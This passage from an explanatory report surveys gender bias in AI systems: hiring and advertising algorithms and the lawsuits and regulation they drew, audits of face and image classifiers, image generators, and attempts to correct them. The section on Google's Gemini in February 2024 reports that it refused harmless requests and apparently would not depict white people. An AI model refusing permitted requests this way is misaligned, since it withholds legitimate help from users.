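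France's Defender of Rights reached a similar conclusion in October 2025. It found that Meta's system treated users differently because of their gender and classed this as indirect discrimination, according to Reuters' *Meta rejects French rights watchdog's ruling against algorithm* (2025). Different treatment because of gender sounds more like the textbook definition of direct discrimination, but the distinction blurs when software uses gender as one of many signals to predict what someone will click on. Meta rejected the finding. Neither body's conclusion binds Meta as a court judgment would, so both depend on Meta's cooperation or on further legal action.

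Labour statistics are a poor standard for judging who sees a job advertisement, because a woman who would like to become a mechanic needs to see the advertisement even if few mechanics are women. Meta could point out that an audience that is 96% male may look much like the occupation. In the British test, a quarter of the people who saw an advertisement for pilots were women, a much larger share than among working airline pilots.

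### US law since April 2025

In April 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to give the lowest priority to enforcing rules on disparate impact. He argued in the order that the doctrine pushes employers to balance their workforces by race and sex to avoid lawsuits. The EEOC is therefore much less likely to bring a case about a model like Amazon's than about a rule like the one alleged at iTutorGroup. But the order could not repeal the law on hiring, which Congress wrote, and workers can still sue under it.

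The largest current case is *Mobley v. Workday*. More than 11,500 organisations use Workday's recruitment software. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs want to sue on behalf of nationwide groups of applicants, alleging discrimination based on race, sex, age and disability. More than 15,000 people have joined the age claim. Law360's *Workday Can't Knock Calif. Law Claims Out Of AI Bias Suit* reports that a judge refused to dismiss claims under California law in June 2026.

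In November, Workday asked the court not to let the applicants sue as groups. It argued that it made none of the hiring decisions, that two different companies had built the three disputed features, and that each customer decides whether and how to use them. The customers' choices are a real difficulty for the plaintiffs, because a disparate impact claim must identify a particular practice and two employers may have used the same software differently. They are a less convincing reason never to hold vendors responsible. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights holds employers responsible when recruitment software discriminates, but an employer may be unable to inspect or change a model it rents.

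A newer suit concerns layoffs rather than hiring. Ortutay and Olson (2026), in *26 Meta employees sue, alleging AI-driven layoff picks hit workers*, report the employees' claim that Meta used activity data and algorithm-assisted rankings to choose whom to lay off. The employees argue that people on protected leave could not build up the scores. Eight of the 26 are women who had taken maternity or pregnancy-related leave, and four are men who had taken parental leave. If their account is right, a score that takes no account of sex could still put women at greater risk of being laid off because they take more leave. Meta says that people made the decisions, not AI. Sellers (2026), in *Judge won't block Meta layoffs over AI discrimination claims*, reports that a judge declined to block the layoffs but saw "serious questions".

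Some states and cities have made their own rules. Since 2023, New York City has required employers that use automated tools to screen candidates to publish a yearly independent audit comparing results by sex and race, though the city sets no score they must reach. California's regulations of October 2025 confirm that its discrimination law covers automated decisions and require employers to keep related records for four years. Since January 2026, Illinois has banned employers from using AI that has the effect of discriminating, whatever they intended, and has required them to tell workers when they use AI.

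### Hiring under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, a 2024 law, classes recruitment software as high-risk, including software that places targeted job advertisements, filters applications or evaluates candidates. The makers of such software must check the training data for biases that could lead to discrimination, take steps to reduce them, document how the system works and design it so that people can oversee it. Employers must assign competent people to that oversight, monitor the system and inform the workers and applicants it affects.

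These duties were due to apply from August 2026. An amendment postponed them to December 2, 2027, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) in The National Law Review. Until then, applicants can rely on the existing European ban on direct and indirect discrimination.

A check of the training data could have shown Amazon that its ten years of résumés came mostly from men. Such a check would not have revealed the price effect that Lambrecht and Tucker described, because the higher cost of reaching women came from other advertisers' bids. To detect that effect, a company would have to monitor who saw its advertisements. It is also debatable whether an advertisement aimed at all adults is "targeted" when the platform, rather than the employer, narrows the audience.

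### Whether companies should be liable without intent

The main argument for liability for effects is that without it, hardly anyone would be responsible for what a trained model does. Nobody at Amazon wrote a rule against women's chess clubs. If Anna had to prove intent, an employer would be safer using a model it didn't understand than a written rule, and would have a reason not to test the model. Anna might not know that software had scored her. Making the employer liable for effects gives it a reason to look for them, which it can do far more easily than she can.

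Opponents reply that unequal results have many causes, and that it is unfair to hold a company responsible for all of them. The website in Lambrecht and Tucker's campaign had asked Facebook to show its advertisement to everyone, and could not control what retailers would pay to reach women. This is a strong objection to blaming the website, but a weaker defence of Facebook, which ran the auction, could see the results and had forbidden the website's remedy. Lambrecht and Tucker suggest that platforms let advertisers choose to distribute views equally. Facebook has already agreed, in a settlement with the US Justice Department, to build a system to address discrimination in the delivery of housing advertisements.

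The April 2025 order reflects a concern that employers will use quotas to protect themselves. If software passes 30% of men and 20% of women, the quickest fix is to lower the pass mark for women, which would itself be disparate treatment. Employers may well feel pressure to do this, but the law doesn't require equal results. An employer can keep a test that women fail more often than men if it measures something the job requires, or it can look for a better test. Dropping the word "executed" from a scoring model, for example, would treat every applicant alike, and the employer would probably lose nothing by it.

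US law also treats unintended discrimination more leniently. Under the main federal law on sex discrimination at work, a woman who proves intent can receive damages for distress and, from a private employer, punitive damages, both up to a limit. If she proves only an unequal effect, she can receive lost pay and a court order to change the practice.

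## 2015 to 2022: how vision systems classified men and women

Facebook's software classified images automatically, so it could choose who saw an advertisement based on a picture that no user could see. By 2016, several companies were selling other firms vision software to name the things in a photograph or classify a face as male or female. Much of the gender bias in such software came from the photographs and descriptions it learned from. Some came from training that rewards safe guesses, which can make a model more stereotyped than its data.

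### More women cooking than in the training data

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Men Also Like Shopping*, introduced a measure of this effect a year before they built the WinoBias test. They used imSitu, a collection of web photographs in which annotators had recorded the activity and who was doing it. For each activity, they calculated the share of women:

b(cooking, woman) = c(cooking, woman) / [c(cooking, woman) + c(cooking, man)]

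Here c is the number of photographs with that combination. Bias amplification is the share in a model's predictions about new photographs minus the share in the training photographs. Women did the cooking in 66% of the training photographs and 84% of the predictions, an amplification of 18 percentage points. The paper's summary describes cooking as "over 33% more likely" to involve women in the training set, but 33 is the gap between women's and men's shares in percentage points. Women were cooking about twice as often as men in the training photographs and about five times as often in the predictions.

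A model trained for accuracy exaggerates imbalances in its data because the more common answer is its best guess when the evidence is unclear. Suppose it classifies 100 new photographs of people cooking, 66 of women and 34 of men. In 47 of them the cook is clearly visible, and the model correctly identifies 31 women and 16 men. In the other 53 the cook is turned away or half hidden. If the model answers "woman" for all 53, it gets 35 right and 18 wrong. Its predictions then contain 84 women and 16 men, the same split that Zhao and colleagues found. If it answered "woman" for a random 66% of the unclear photographs, the totals would be about right, but it would make about 24 mistakes instead of 18. Translation software that wrote "he" for every doctor exaggerated an imbalance for the same reason.

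Amplification averaged 5 points for activities in imSitu and 3.6 points for objects in COCO, another widely used collection. It was much larger in some cases, such as serving, where men were 40% of the people in the training photographs but only 12% in the predictions. But fewer than half of the activities showed any amplification.

Zhao and colleagues reduced the amplification by adjusting the model's scores until the predicted shares came closer to those in the training photographs. This cut average amplification by 40.5% for activities and 47.5% for objects, with almost no loss of accuracy. For cooking, the predicted share of men rose only from 16% to 20%, compared with 33% in the training photographs. Even a perfect correction would have reproduced the imbalance in those photographs, so the method suits someone who accepts the training data as the standard.

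Wang, Zhao and colleagues found in *Balanced Datasets Are Not Enough* (2019) that models still amplified associations with gender when the training data had equal numbers of men and women for each activity. One possible reason is that photographs show many things besides the activity, and some of them are also associated with one gender. Wang and Russakovsky pointed out in *Directional Bias Amplification* (2021) that the original measure of bias amplification mixes two errors. A model may guess that a person is a woman because she is cooking, or guess that she is cooking because she is a woman. Developers need to know which error a model is making, because clearer views of the person would help with the first and might worsen the second.

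### Guessing who is on the snowboard

Programs that caption photographs often have to choose between "man", "woman" and "person". Burns, Hendricks and colleagues found in *Women also Snowboard* (2018) that these programs relied on the surroundings to choose. For example, an umbrella made "woman" more likely, whoever was holding it.

The people who wrote the example captions had made similar guesses. Some wrote "man" about a snowboarder whose gender the photograph did not show. Men also outnumbered women by about three to one in the photographs that Burns and colleagues used. A standard program then described people as men more often than the annotators had. Among people shown with motorcycles, 81% were men in the program's captions, compared with 40% in the human captions.

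Their remedy, Equalizer, added two penalties to the program's training. For the first, they painted over the person in each photograph with a flat colour, so that only the surroundings remained, and penalised the program by:

|p(woman) − p(man)|

If the program gives "man" a probability of 0.7 and "woman" 0.1 for a snowboarder it can't see, the penalty is 0.6. It falls to zero only when the two words are equally likely. For the second penalty, the person is visible. When the photograph shows a woman, the penalty is approximately:

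p(man) / p(woman)

With probabilities of 0.2 for "man", 0.5 for "woman" and 0.3 for "person", this penalty is 0.4. The program can lower it by making "man" less likely, without making "person" less likely. The first penalty therefore discourages guessing from the scene, and the second encourages using the person's appearance.

A standard program wrongly described 34.1% of women as men, while Equalizer did so for 13.0%. The error rate for men was similar in both, at 4.2% for the standard program and 4.6% for Equalizer. Training the standard program on equal numbers of men and women only reduced its error rate for women to 33.8%.

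Equalizer improved partly because it wrote "person" or another neutral word more often than the standard program did. It used the right gender word for more of the women (57% compared with 46%) but, because of the neutral words, for fewer of the men (59% compared with 75%). That seems a good trade for most captions, since "person" is vague but true. However, Equalizer still used the scene to choose gender words. When Burns and colleagues painted over the people in the test photographs, it wrote male words about twice as often as female ones.

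In *Quantifying Societal Bias Amplification in Image Captioning* (2022), Hirota, Nakashima and Garcia removed the gender words from captions and trained a classifier to guess the person's gender from the remaining words. By this measure, Equalizer's captions were more biased than those of the program it was meant to improve. A program might correctly write "woman" and then mention a kitchen that isn't in the picture. Correcting the most visible association had left others in place, as it had with the repaired word vectors.

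### The Gender Shades audit

Face classifiers, unlike captioning programs, work from a close-up of the face, but they can still fail far more often on some groups than on others. Average accuracy can hide this. In IJB-A, a US government test set, 59.4% of the people were lighter-skinned men and 4.4% were darker-skinned women. A program that misclassified all the darker-skinned women and nobody else would have been 95.6% accurate.

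In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) built a more balanced test from official photographs of 1,270 members of parliament. They chose Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden, where women held a large share of the seats. A dermatologist classified each person's skin on the six-point Fitzpatrick scale. Buolamwini and Gebru counted the first three types as lighter and the other three as darker, then divided each group by gender. Darker-skinned women made up 21.3% of the set and lighter-skinned men 30.3%.

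"Gender Shades" tested gender classifiers from Microsoft, IBM and Face++, a Chinese service, in April and May 2017. The last column of the table gives the result for darker-skinned women in a repeat test in August 2018.

| Error rate | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men | Everyone | Darker women, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% | 6.3% | 1.5% |
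| Face++ | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% | 10.0% | 4.1% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% | 12.1% | 17.0% |

Because the software could answer only "male" or "female", every woman it misclassified was labeled a man. IBM's classifier did this to about 94 of the 271 darker-skinned women. Comparing error rates only by gender or only by skin type would have hidden how concentrated the errors were among darker-skinned women. Face++ was slightly more accurate on darker-skinned men than on lighter-skinned men, but it misclassified more than a third of darker-skinned women.

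The pattern remained when Buolamwini and Gebru looked only at South Africa, whose photographs were good and whose members of parliament had a wide range of skin types. They checked this because the European parliaments generally supplied sharper pictures than the African ones, which might have caused the difference. In the South African photographs, Microsoft's system misclassified 23.8% of the darker-skinned women and no one else.

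The companies had not published their training data, so outsiders could not establish what caused the bias. The most likely cause is that the data included too few darker-skinned women, but skin colour itself may not have caused the errors. Buolamwini and Gebru suggested that the data might have contained too few examples of the facial shapes, or ways of presenting oneself as a woman, that were common among the women who were misclassified. If so, the classifiers had learned what a woman looks like mainly from lighter-skinned women. None of the companies had reported accuracy by group, and there is no sign that anyone intended it to differ.

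The researchers sent their results to the companies in December 2017, two months before publishing the names. IBM released a new version 66 days later, and Microsoft and Face++ did so after about six months. In *Actionable Auditing*, Raji and Buolamwini (2019) repeated the test and found that the three companies' error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not included, misclassified 31.4% and 22.5% of darker-skinned women. The comparison suggests that public naming pushed companies to act, but nobody had measured Amazon or Kairos in 2017, so they may have improved too.

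IBM reported an error rate of 3.5% for darker-skinned women in its own version of the test, while Raji and Buolamwini measured 17.0%. IBM had counted only answers with a confidence score of at least 99%. In its effort to gather more varied faces, it also used photographs from the website Flickr without asking the people in them.

The quick improvement in gender classification did not extend to every use of face analysis. In 2019 NIST tested 189 algorithms for face recognition, which checks whether two photographs show the same person. Depending on the algorithm, false matches were 10 to 100 times as common for African American and Asian faces as for white faces, and they were often most common for African American women. In 2024 NIST tested six programs that estimate age, and they were almost always less accurate for women than for men.

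In a test published in December 2025, Britain's National Physical Laboratory examined the software that police were using to search the national police database for a face. At one setting, 9.9% of searches for black women who were not in the database returned a false match, compared with 0.4% for black men and 0.04% for white people. Such errors can do more harm than the insult of a mistaken gender label, because they can lead police to question the wrong woman. The Home Office said it had bought a replacement.

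### Congresswomen as television presenters

Software can also be biased when its answers are correct. In *Diagnosing Gender Bias in Image Recognition Systems*, Schwemmer, Knight and colleagues (2020) tested services that label photographs, using official portraits of members of the US Congress, who all had the same job and posed in business clothes. Google's labels for Congresswoman Lucille Roybal-Allard included "television presenter", "smiling" and "black hair". Its labels for Senator Steve Daines included "official", "businessperson" and "spokesperson".

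On average, Google gave women 5.3 labels about their bodies and physical traits, compared with 1.8 for men. It gave men 4.7 labels about occupation, compared with 3.0 for women. The only occupation it assigned more often to women was "television presenter". These labels reflect a power norm as well as a gender norm, because they associate men with authority and women with being looked at.

Schwemmer and colleagues had people check Google's labels on a separate set of politicians' photographs from Twitter, and the checkers mostly agreed with the labels. The bias came from which correct labels the software selected. The researchers therefore used conditional demographic parity, under which a label should appear equally often for men and women whose photographs contain the thing it names. By their count, women were 1.1 times as likely as men to have visible hair, but Google applied "hairstyle"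 to more than half of the women and hardly any of the men.

Google's software also detected women less often than men. In the portraits, it detected 85.8% of the men and 75.5% of the women. In the Twitter photographs, it detected 45.3% of the men and 25.8% of the women whom human coders saw.

Amazon's service labelled some congresswomen "girl" and "kid", although the youngest member was 34. Microsoft's added "kitchen" and "cake" to portraits that showed neither. Google's put "girl" on about 5% of the images that congresswomen posted and 1.5% of those that congressmen posted. A researcher who relied on these labels might conclude that the women posted more pictures of children, when many of the "girls" could have been the congresswomen themselves.

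Google did not disclose how it had trained the service, so any explanation of how the service learned the norm is partly a guess. People who describe photographs may mention women's hair more often than men's, and a model trained on their descriptions would learn to do the same. The available labels also matter. ImageNet, a collection of more than 14 million photographs that developers often used for training, took its categories from an older database of English words that included misogynistic terms. ImageNet's creators later removed many of the offensive terms.

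Newer models, which answer questions about a photograph instead of returning a fixed list of labels, still have this problem. Fraser and Kiritchenko (2024) tested several of them with sets of nearly identical artificial images that varied the person's apparent gender or race. The answers differed significantly by both gender and race. This is closer to a paired test than the portraits were, because the clothes and background stayed almost the same.

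### Image filters and women's bodies

Websites use filters that score how sexual an image is, and may hide images with high scores. In 2023 the journalists Gianluca Mauro and Hilke Schellmann tested filters from Microsoft, Google and Amazon for The Guardian and found that they often rated everyday pictures of women as more sexual than comparable pictures of men. Microsoft's filter rated a medical photograph of a breast examination as explicitly sexual with 82% confidence.

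Mauro also tested Microsoft's filter on himself. It gave him a "raciness" score of 22% when he was bare-chested in long trousers, 97% when he put on a bra, and 99% when he held the bra beside him. His body had not changed, so the filter had evidently learned to treat an item of women's clothing as a sign of sexual content. An umbrella had influenced the captioning program in a similar way.

The journalists chose a small number of photographs, so their results can't show how often the filters make such mistakes. But the results do show how a representational harm can become an allocative one. If a platform uses the score to limit who sees an image, a midwife who posts a photograph of a pregnant customer may reach fewer people than a personal trainer who posts a shirtless man. The filters probably learned the norm from training images that people had labelled as racy or harmless.

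### Two genders, read from a face

All of these tests counted a classifier as correct if its answer matched the gender that other people saw. In *The Misgendering Machines* (2018), Os Keyes objected to the task itself and examined how researchers in automatic gender recognition used the word "gender". According to Privacy International's *Facial recognition research erases trans and nonbinary people*, more than 90% of the 58 papers Keyes examined treated gender as having two values, and more than 70% treated it as unchangeable. Of the papers specifically about gender, more than 80% treated it as purely physical.

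On that view, software can determine gender from a face much as it can estimate the distance between the eyes. This leaves no place for transgender people, whose gender differs from the sex recorded at birth, or non-binary people, who are neither simply men nor simply women. Keyes therefore did not think better accuracy was enough to solve the problem.

In *How Computers See Gender*, Scheuerman, Paul and Brubaker (2019) tested services from Amazon, Clarifai, IBM and Microsoft on 2,450 Instagram photographs, 350 for each of seven hashtags that people had used to describe their own gender. The services correctly classified 98.3% of the photographs tagged "woman" and 97.6% of those tagged "man", but 87.3% of those tagged "transwoman" and 70.5% of those tagged "transman". Accuracy was zero for the other three tags, "agender", "genderqueer" and "nonbinary", because the services could classify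 people only as male or female.

The tags overlap, and people who post selfies under them may not be typical, so these percentages aren't estimates for everyone. No sample could change the zero, because the designers had specified only two answers. Whether or not they thought about the people left out, the exclusion was part of the design, unlike the errors reported in Gender Shades, which more varied training data could reduce.

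Adding "non-binary" as a third label would do little good, because non-binary people don't share a look that software could learn. A classifier trained to find one might apply the label to any woman with short hair. One genderqueer user in the study had written in capitals that nobody should call them "girl" or "she", and every service with a gender classifier classified them as female. Scheuerman and colleagues also note that a correct label might please some people, such as a trans woman having a bad day who is labeled a "girl". But the same software classified other trans women as men.

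### Reasons to use a gender classifier, and its withdrawal

Gender classifiers can help people study or reduce inequality. Pew Research Center's *The challenges of using machine learning to identify gender in images* (2019) explains that its researchers wanted to know how often women appeared in image search results and in news photographs on Facebook, but had thousands of images, too many for people to sort. The software doesn't have to classify every person correctly to be useful for counting, but unequal error rates still distort the total. Suppose a collection shows 500 women and 500 men, and a classifier has the error rates of Microsoft's in 2017, 10.7% for women and 2.6% for men. It would count about 460 women and 540 men, and a researcher would report a shortage of women that didn't exist. Someone who knows the error rates for similar photographs can correct the count.

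A decision about one person can't be corrected in this way. According to VentureBeat's *A transgender AI researcher's nightmare scenarios for facial recognition software*, some ticket machines in Berlin used gender recognition in 2019 to give women a discount for International Women's Day. Keyes worried about how such systems would affect transgender people and others who don't fit strict definitions of male and female. A woman misclassified as a man would have had to pay full price or dispute the result. A button marked "I am a woman" would have avoided this problem. Some men would have pressed it too, but the cost of a few undeserved discounts seems small.

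In February 2020, Google stopped its Cloud Vision service from labelling people as "man" or "woman". VentureBeat's *Google Cloud AI removes gender labels from Cloud Vision API to avoid bias* quotes the company's explanation that gender "cannot be inferred by appearance". This is too strong a claim about the average photograph, since the answers from the services that Scheuerman and colleagues tested matched the tags "woman" and "man" about 98% of the time. The argument works better for individuals, because neither the software nor its user can tell from the picture which answers are wrong.

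Microsoft followed in June 2022 after a two-year review of its rules for AI, as Fortune (2022) reported. It closed the gender feature to new customers at once and gave existing ones a year to stop using it, along with features that inferred age, emotion, hair and makeup. Microsoft argued in *Responsible AI investments and safeguards for facial recognition* that customers could use such predictions to stereotype people, discriminate against them or unfairly deny them services. It kept an exception for controlled uses that help people with disabilities. A blind person may want to know who is in a photograph, and a description without gender would give them less information than a sighted person gets.

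Both companies could remove the feature without removing the associations their software had learned. A service that no longer returns "woman" can still return "hairstyle" for congresswomen and "businessperson" for congressmen. Amazon kept its gender classifier but warned customers not to use it to determine a person's gender identity. The EU's AI Act bans systems that infer traits such as race, religion or sexual orientation from faces or other biometric data, but gender is not one of the listed traits.

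Chatbots that accept images have since made a separate gender classifier less necessary. When a user uploads a photograph and asks for a description, the answer often includes "a man" or "a woman" because the model learned from captions that used those words.

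## 2020 to 2026: image generators and attempts to correct them

A model can learn from captioned pictures to make images as well as describe them. In January 2021, OpenAI introduced DALL-E, which produces an image from a written description. Stable Diffusion, which anyone could download and run, followed in August 2022. Training such generators required more captions than people could have written by hand, so developers collected pictures from the web along with the text that websites had attached to them.

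### What the image collections contained

In 2020 the Massachusetts Institute of Technology withdrew TinyImages, a collection of 80 million small pictures, after researchers reported racist slurs and insults for women among its labels. Developers were already moving to larger collections. Birhane, Prabhu and Kahembwe (2021), in *Multimodal datasets*, examined one of these, LAION-400M, which pairs about 414 million pictures with their alt text, the description a web page supplies for people who can't see the picture. Its builders wanted an open substitute for the private collections used to train DALL-E and CLIP, an OpenAI model that scores how well a picture and a text match.

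Birhane and colleagues typed ordinary words into the collection's search tool. "Mummy", "aunty", "abuela" (Spanish for "grandmother"), "big" and "small" all returned images from pornographic websites. Some of the images they found showed rape, and others were doctored photographs of famous women.

The search tool relied on CLIP, so the fault could have been in the search rather than the collection. The researchers therefore also counted captions. Of the 37,769 pairs whose text contained "Latina", 28% also had a sexual term in the text or web address, compared with 34% for "desi", a word for South Asian people, and 16% for "nun". These percentages may be too high, because the list of sexual terms included "hot", and a simple text search for "hot" also finds "photo" and "hotel". But LAION's builders had estimated that sexual content made up less than 1% of the whole collection, and even with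 an average that low, the rate can be much higher among pictures of particular groups of women.

A generator learns from these pairs much as a word-vector program learns from neighbouring words. Suppose 200 of every 1,000 pictures captioned "Latina" are pornographic, and 5 of every 1,000 captioned "engineer". A model trained to produce pictures that fit their captions will make smaller errors if it treats bare skin as part of what "Latina" means. Nobody has to program that link, and the people who wrote the captions were probably trying to attract visitors from search engines.

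Developers had a reason to accept such data. The Google team behind ALIGN, a model trained on more than a billion pictures with alt text, argued that careful selection is expensive and limits the size of a collection. One person checking LAION-400M at a picture a second, day and night, would need 13 years. But filtering could be automated. The builders of an earlier collection, Conceptual Captions, used image filters, including detectors for pornography and profanity, that discarded more than 65% of the candidates. LAION's builders chose size, knowing that some sexual images would remain. A larger successor to LAION-400M supplied the training pictures for the first versions of Stable Diffusion.

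### From a prompt to a picture

Stable Diffusion makes pictures by gradually removing random noise, which looks like television static. During training, a program adds noise to captioned pictures, and a neural network learns to predict that noise from the noisy picture and its caption. To make a new picture, the system starts with random noise and uses a text encoder (often CLIP's) to turn the user's prompt into vectors. The network uses these vectors to predict the noise in the image, and the system removes a little of it. These last two steps repeat, perhaps 30 times, until the picture is clear.

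In each round the network usually makes two predictions, one with the prompt and one without, and the program exaggerates the difference:

guided prediction = prediction without prompt + s × (prediction with prompt − prediction without prompt)

A common value for the guidance scale s is 7.5. Suppose, greatly simplifying, that one number measures how far a round moves the picture towards a female appearance, and that it is 0 without a prompt and 0.02 with the prompt "a photo of a nurse". The guided value is 0 + 7.5 × (0.02 − 0) = 0.15. A slight association between nurses and women therefore has a much larger effect, and it acts again in the next round. This may be one reason image generators amplify bias.

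A prompt for a picture of a nurse may not specify gender, but the nurse in a realistic picture usually has to look like a man or a woman. The gender can come from the text encoder, whose vectors may associate "nurse" with women, or from the image-generating network, which was trained on many pictures of nurses. The random noise used to generate the image also affects the gender, so the same prompt can produce a female nurse on one attempt and a male nurse on the next.

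*FAIRT2V* (2026), a study of video generators, concludes that gender bias comes mainly from the text. The study measured how strongly CLIP's vectors for 16 occupations leaned towards one gender, then generated videos of CEOs, doctors, nurses and teachers. When a prompt stated a gender, the people in the videos consistently had that gender. The network can therefore produce either gender, but this alone doesn't establish where the gender comes from when the prompt says only "doctor". It might still come from the pictures the network was trained on.

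### Audits of job prompts

The first large audits of image generators appeared in 2023. Bianchi and colleagues tested DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion with prompts about occupations. According to *Newer Is Not Fairer* (Gupta and Brown, 2026), the images followed historical stereotypes rather than the current workforce. Luccioni and colleagues tested about 150 occupations in Stable Diffusion and other generators, and the images showed mostly men and mostly white people.

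Gupta and Brown tested whether later models had improved. They used four versions of Stable Diffusion, released between 2022 and 2024, and generated 100 images per version for each of 20 jobs. A face classifier labelled the people as men or women. The table compares the results with US labour statistics for 2023 and with equal shares of men and women.

| Version | Images of men | Women, against labour statistics | Average distance of each job from equal shares |
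|---|---|---|---|
| SD 1.5 | 77.0% | 27.1 points too few | 28.9 points |
| SD 2.1 | 77.3% | 27.6 points too few | 31.5 points |
| SDXL | 81.0% | 31.2 points too few | 32.5 points |
| SD 3 Medium | 70.1% | 20.4 points too few | 29.1 points |

Of the four Stable Diffusion (SD) versions, SD 3 Medium comes closest to labour statistics, but it is no closer than SD 1.5 to showing equal shares of women and men. The increase in women was mostly in jobs traditionally associated with women. The published averages imply that women's share of images for the ten jobs in that group rose from about 40% in SD 1.5 to 55% in SD 3 Medium. Their share stayed at 5% or 6% for the ten jobs associated with men, although women hold about 20% of those jobs on average. Women are 9% of pilots, but they appeared in 12–20% of pilot images from the three earlier versions and 2% of those from SD 3 Medium.

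Job stereotypes explain only part of the skew. Women are 92% of American hair stylists, so a generator that repeated the stereotype would show almost no men in that job, but SDXL showed women in only 31% of its images of hair stylists. Across all four versions, 57.6% of the images for the ten jobs associated with women showed men. The models seem to have learned to treat a man as the default person, much as the designers in Huff and Cooper's study apparently pictured a boy when they wrote for "students".

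A classifier that mistook women for men could produce the same result, and earlier face classifiers made that mistake more often than the reverse. Gupta and Brown checked 50 images by hand and agreed with the classifier on 48. The sample was small, but even an error rate several times higher would not explain the 61-point gap for hair stylists. Some other comparisons are weaker. "Cleaner" could mean a janitor (29% women) or a hotel housekeeper (89%), and the average for "scientist" combines physicists with psychologists. The researchers also had SDXL generate images with a quarter of the pixels it was designed for, which may have affected the images.

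They also tested OpenAI's GPT-image-1 on five jobs, with 20 images each, and reported that 68.5% of the images showed men. That percentage can't be exact for 100 images, but about two-thirds would still be lower than the 84.5% they found for the Stable Diffusion versions on the same jobs.

In *BAFIS*, Klassert, Ulges and Fu (2026) compared pictures from five generators, including Midjourney and DALL-E 3, with German employment statistics, and they too found systematic biases. They also asked people to judge the pictures. The usual measures of bias agreed only partly with those judgements, so a company could improve its score without making its pictures look fairer to the people who use them.

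Video generators have similar problems. In *Gender Bias in Text-to-Video Generation Models* (2025), a case study of OpenAI's Sora, every secretary was a woman.

### The default person

Labour statistics don't apply to a prompt that mentions no job. In *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*, Balestrio (2026) prompted Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image and OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5 for photorealistic pictures of "a person" and three near-synonyms. Each model produced 400 pictures per prompt. The table gives the share that a face classifier labelled as women.

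| Prompt | GPT Image 1.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash Image |
|---|---|---|
| a human being | 0.8% | 86.5% |
| an individual | 8.0% | 89.8% |
| a person | 36.2% | 99.0% |
| someone | 72.5% | 99.5% |
| All four | 29.4% | 93.7% |

Across the two models, 61.5% of the pictures showed women, which would look fairly balanced to anyone who saw only the pooled figure. The difference between the OpenAI model's results for "a human being" and "someone" is hard to explain as a deliberate choice, and most likely reflects the kinds of pictures that accompanied each phrase in the training data.

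Gemini's tendency to show women is harder to interpret. It could come from a correction that went too far, or from the large number of young women in stock photographs and on social media. The people in its pictures had an average estimated age of 26.5, and Balestrio noticed that the women in both models' pictures often wore visible make-up. These observations fit the second explanation better. They also show that a generator can depict women nearly all the time and still follow a gender norm, in this case that a woman in a picture should be young and decorative.

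### Google's correction of February 2024

In February 2024 Google let its Gemini chatbot generate pictures of people, then switched the feature off about three weeks later. Gizmodo (2024) reported that the pictures included Black Nazi soldiers and Black Vikings, and that Gemini apparently refused to generate images of white people. Another widely shared picture showed a woman as pope.

Prabhakar Raghavan, a senior vice president at Google, explained what had happened in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (2024). Google had adjusted the feature to show a range of people when users asked for football players or a person walking a dog, but had failed to allow for prompts where a range was clearly wrong, such as those about a particular historical setting. The model had also become much more cautious than Google intended and refused harmless requests.

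Google specified that images should show a range of people but did not foresee how this would affect pictures of the past. The correction is therefore the same kind of case as the games for "students". Google neither specified nor foresaw the refusals. Attempts to correct text models have also gone too far.

### How adding words to a prompt works

Raghavan did not explain how the adjustment worked. A common method is to add words to the user's prompt before it reaches the generator. OpenAI announced in July 2022 that DALL-E 2 would show more varied people when a prompt left out race or gender, and users soon found evidence that it was adding words to their prompts. When they asked for a person holding a sign, some of the signs showed words such as "black" or "female" that the users had not typed.

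Suppose a generator shows a woman in 5% of its pictures of surgeons but always follows a gender stated in the prompt. If a program adds "female" to a share q of the prompts, women's share of the pictures becomes:

share of women = q + (1 − q) × 0.05

Adding the word to 18% of the prompts raises the share of women to 22%, which matches their proportion among American surgeons. Adding it to 47% raises the share to one half. To choose q, the fraction of prompts that get the word, a developer has to pick a target that a training procedure would have left unstated.

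The program must also leave some prompts unchanged. The prompt "a German soldier in 1943" specifies neither ethnicity nor gender, so a program that checks only whether those details are missing will add them. Raghavan's account of the historical pictures is consistent with this kind of failure.

Adding words to a prompt doesn't always have the intended effect. Balestrio reports that Bianchi and colleagues found only a limited difference when prompts explicitly contradicted a stereotype, whereas the videos in *FAIRT2V* consistently showed the stated gender. These findings may conflict less than they seem to, since Bianchi and colleagues worked with older models and also studied race. *VEAT Quantifies Implicit Associations in Text-to-Video Generator Sora* (2026) added a general instruction against bias, instead of a specific word, to prompts about occupations, Nobel Prizes and the Turing Award,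 and reported "challenges in bias mitigation". Even when the added words work, they leave the model's associations in place, as Google Translate's paired translations did.

Google let Gemini generate pictures of people again in August 2024. In Balestrio's audit of January 2026, the classifier labelled 95.9% of the 1,600 people in Gemini's pictures as white and none as Black. Google may have dropped the correction, or it may apply one only in the Gemini app. Balestrio used the developer API instead.

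### The US order on ideological neutrality

On July 23, 2025, President Trump signed an order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, that treats this kind of correction as a form of bias. He argued that building "ideological biases or social agendas" into models can make their output less accurate, and he called diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) one of the most destructive of these ideologies. One of his examples, evidently Gemini, was a model that had changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and America's Founding Fathers.

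The order applies to language models that federal agencies buy. Its two principles are truth-seeking and ideological neutrality, according to a summary in the policy database AGORA, *Executive Order on Preventing Woke AI In The Federal Government* (2025). Developers may not intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgements in a model's outputs unless the user asks for those judgements or can readily see them. Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025) quotes Trump as writing that the government should be "hesitant to regulate" models sold privately. In December 2025 the Office of Management and Budget told agencies to put the two principles into their contracts and ask vendors for documentation such as model cards, which describe how a model works and what its limits are.

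Because the rule on neutrality concerns intent, a developer who adds "female" to prompts about surgeons might break it, while one whose model shows men in 97% of its pictures of programmers would not, if nobody meant it to. The order covers models that produce language, so a generator that only makes pictures may fall outside it, even though one of the order's main examples is a set of pictures.

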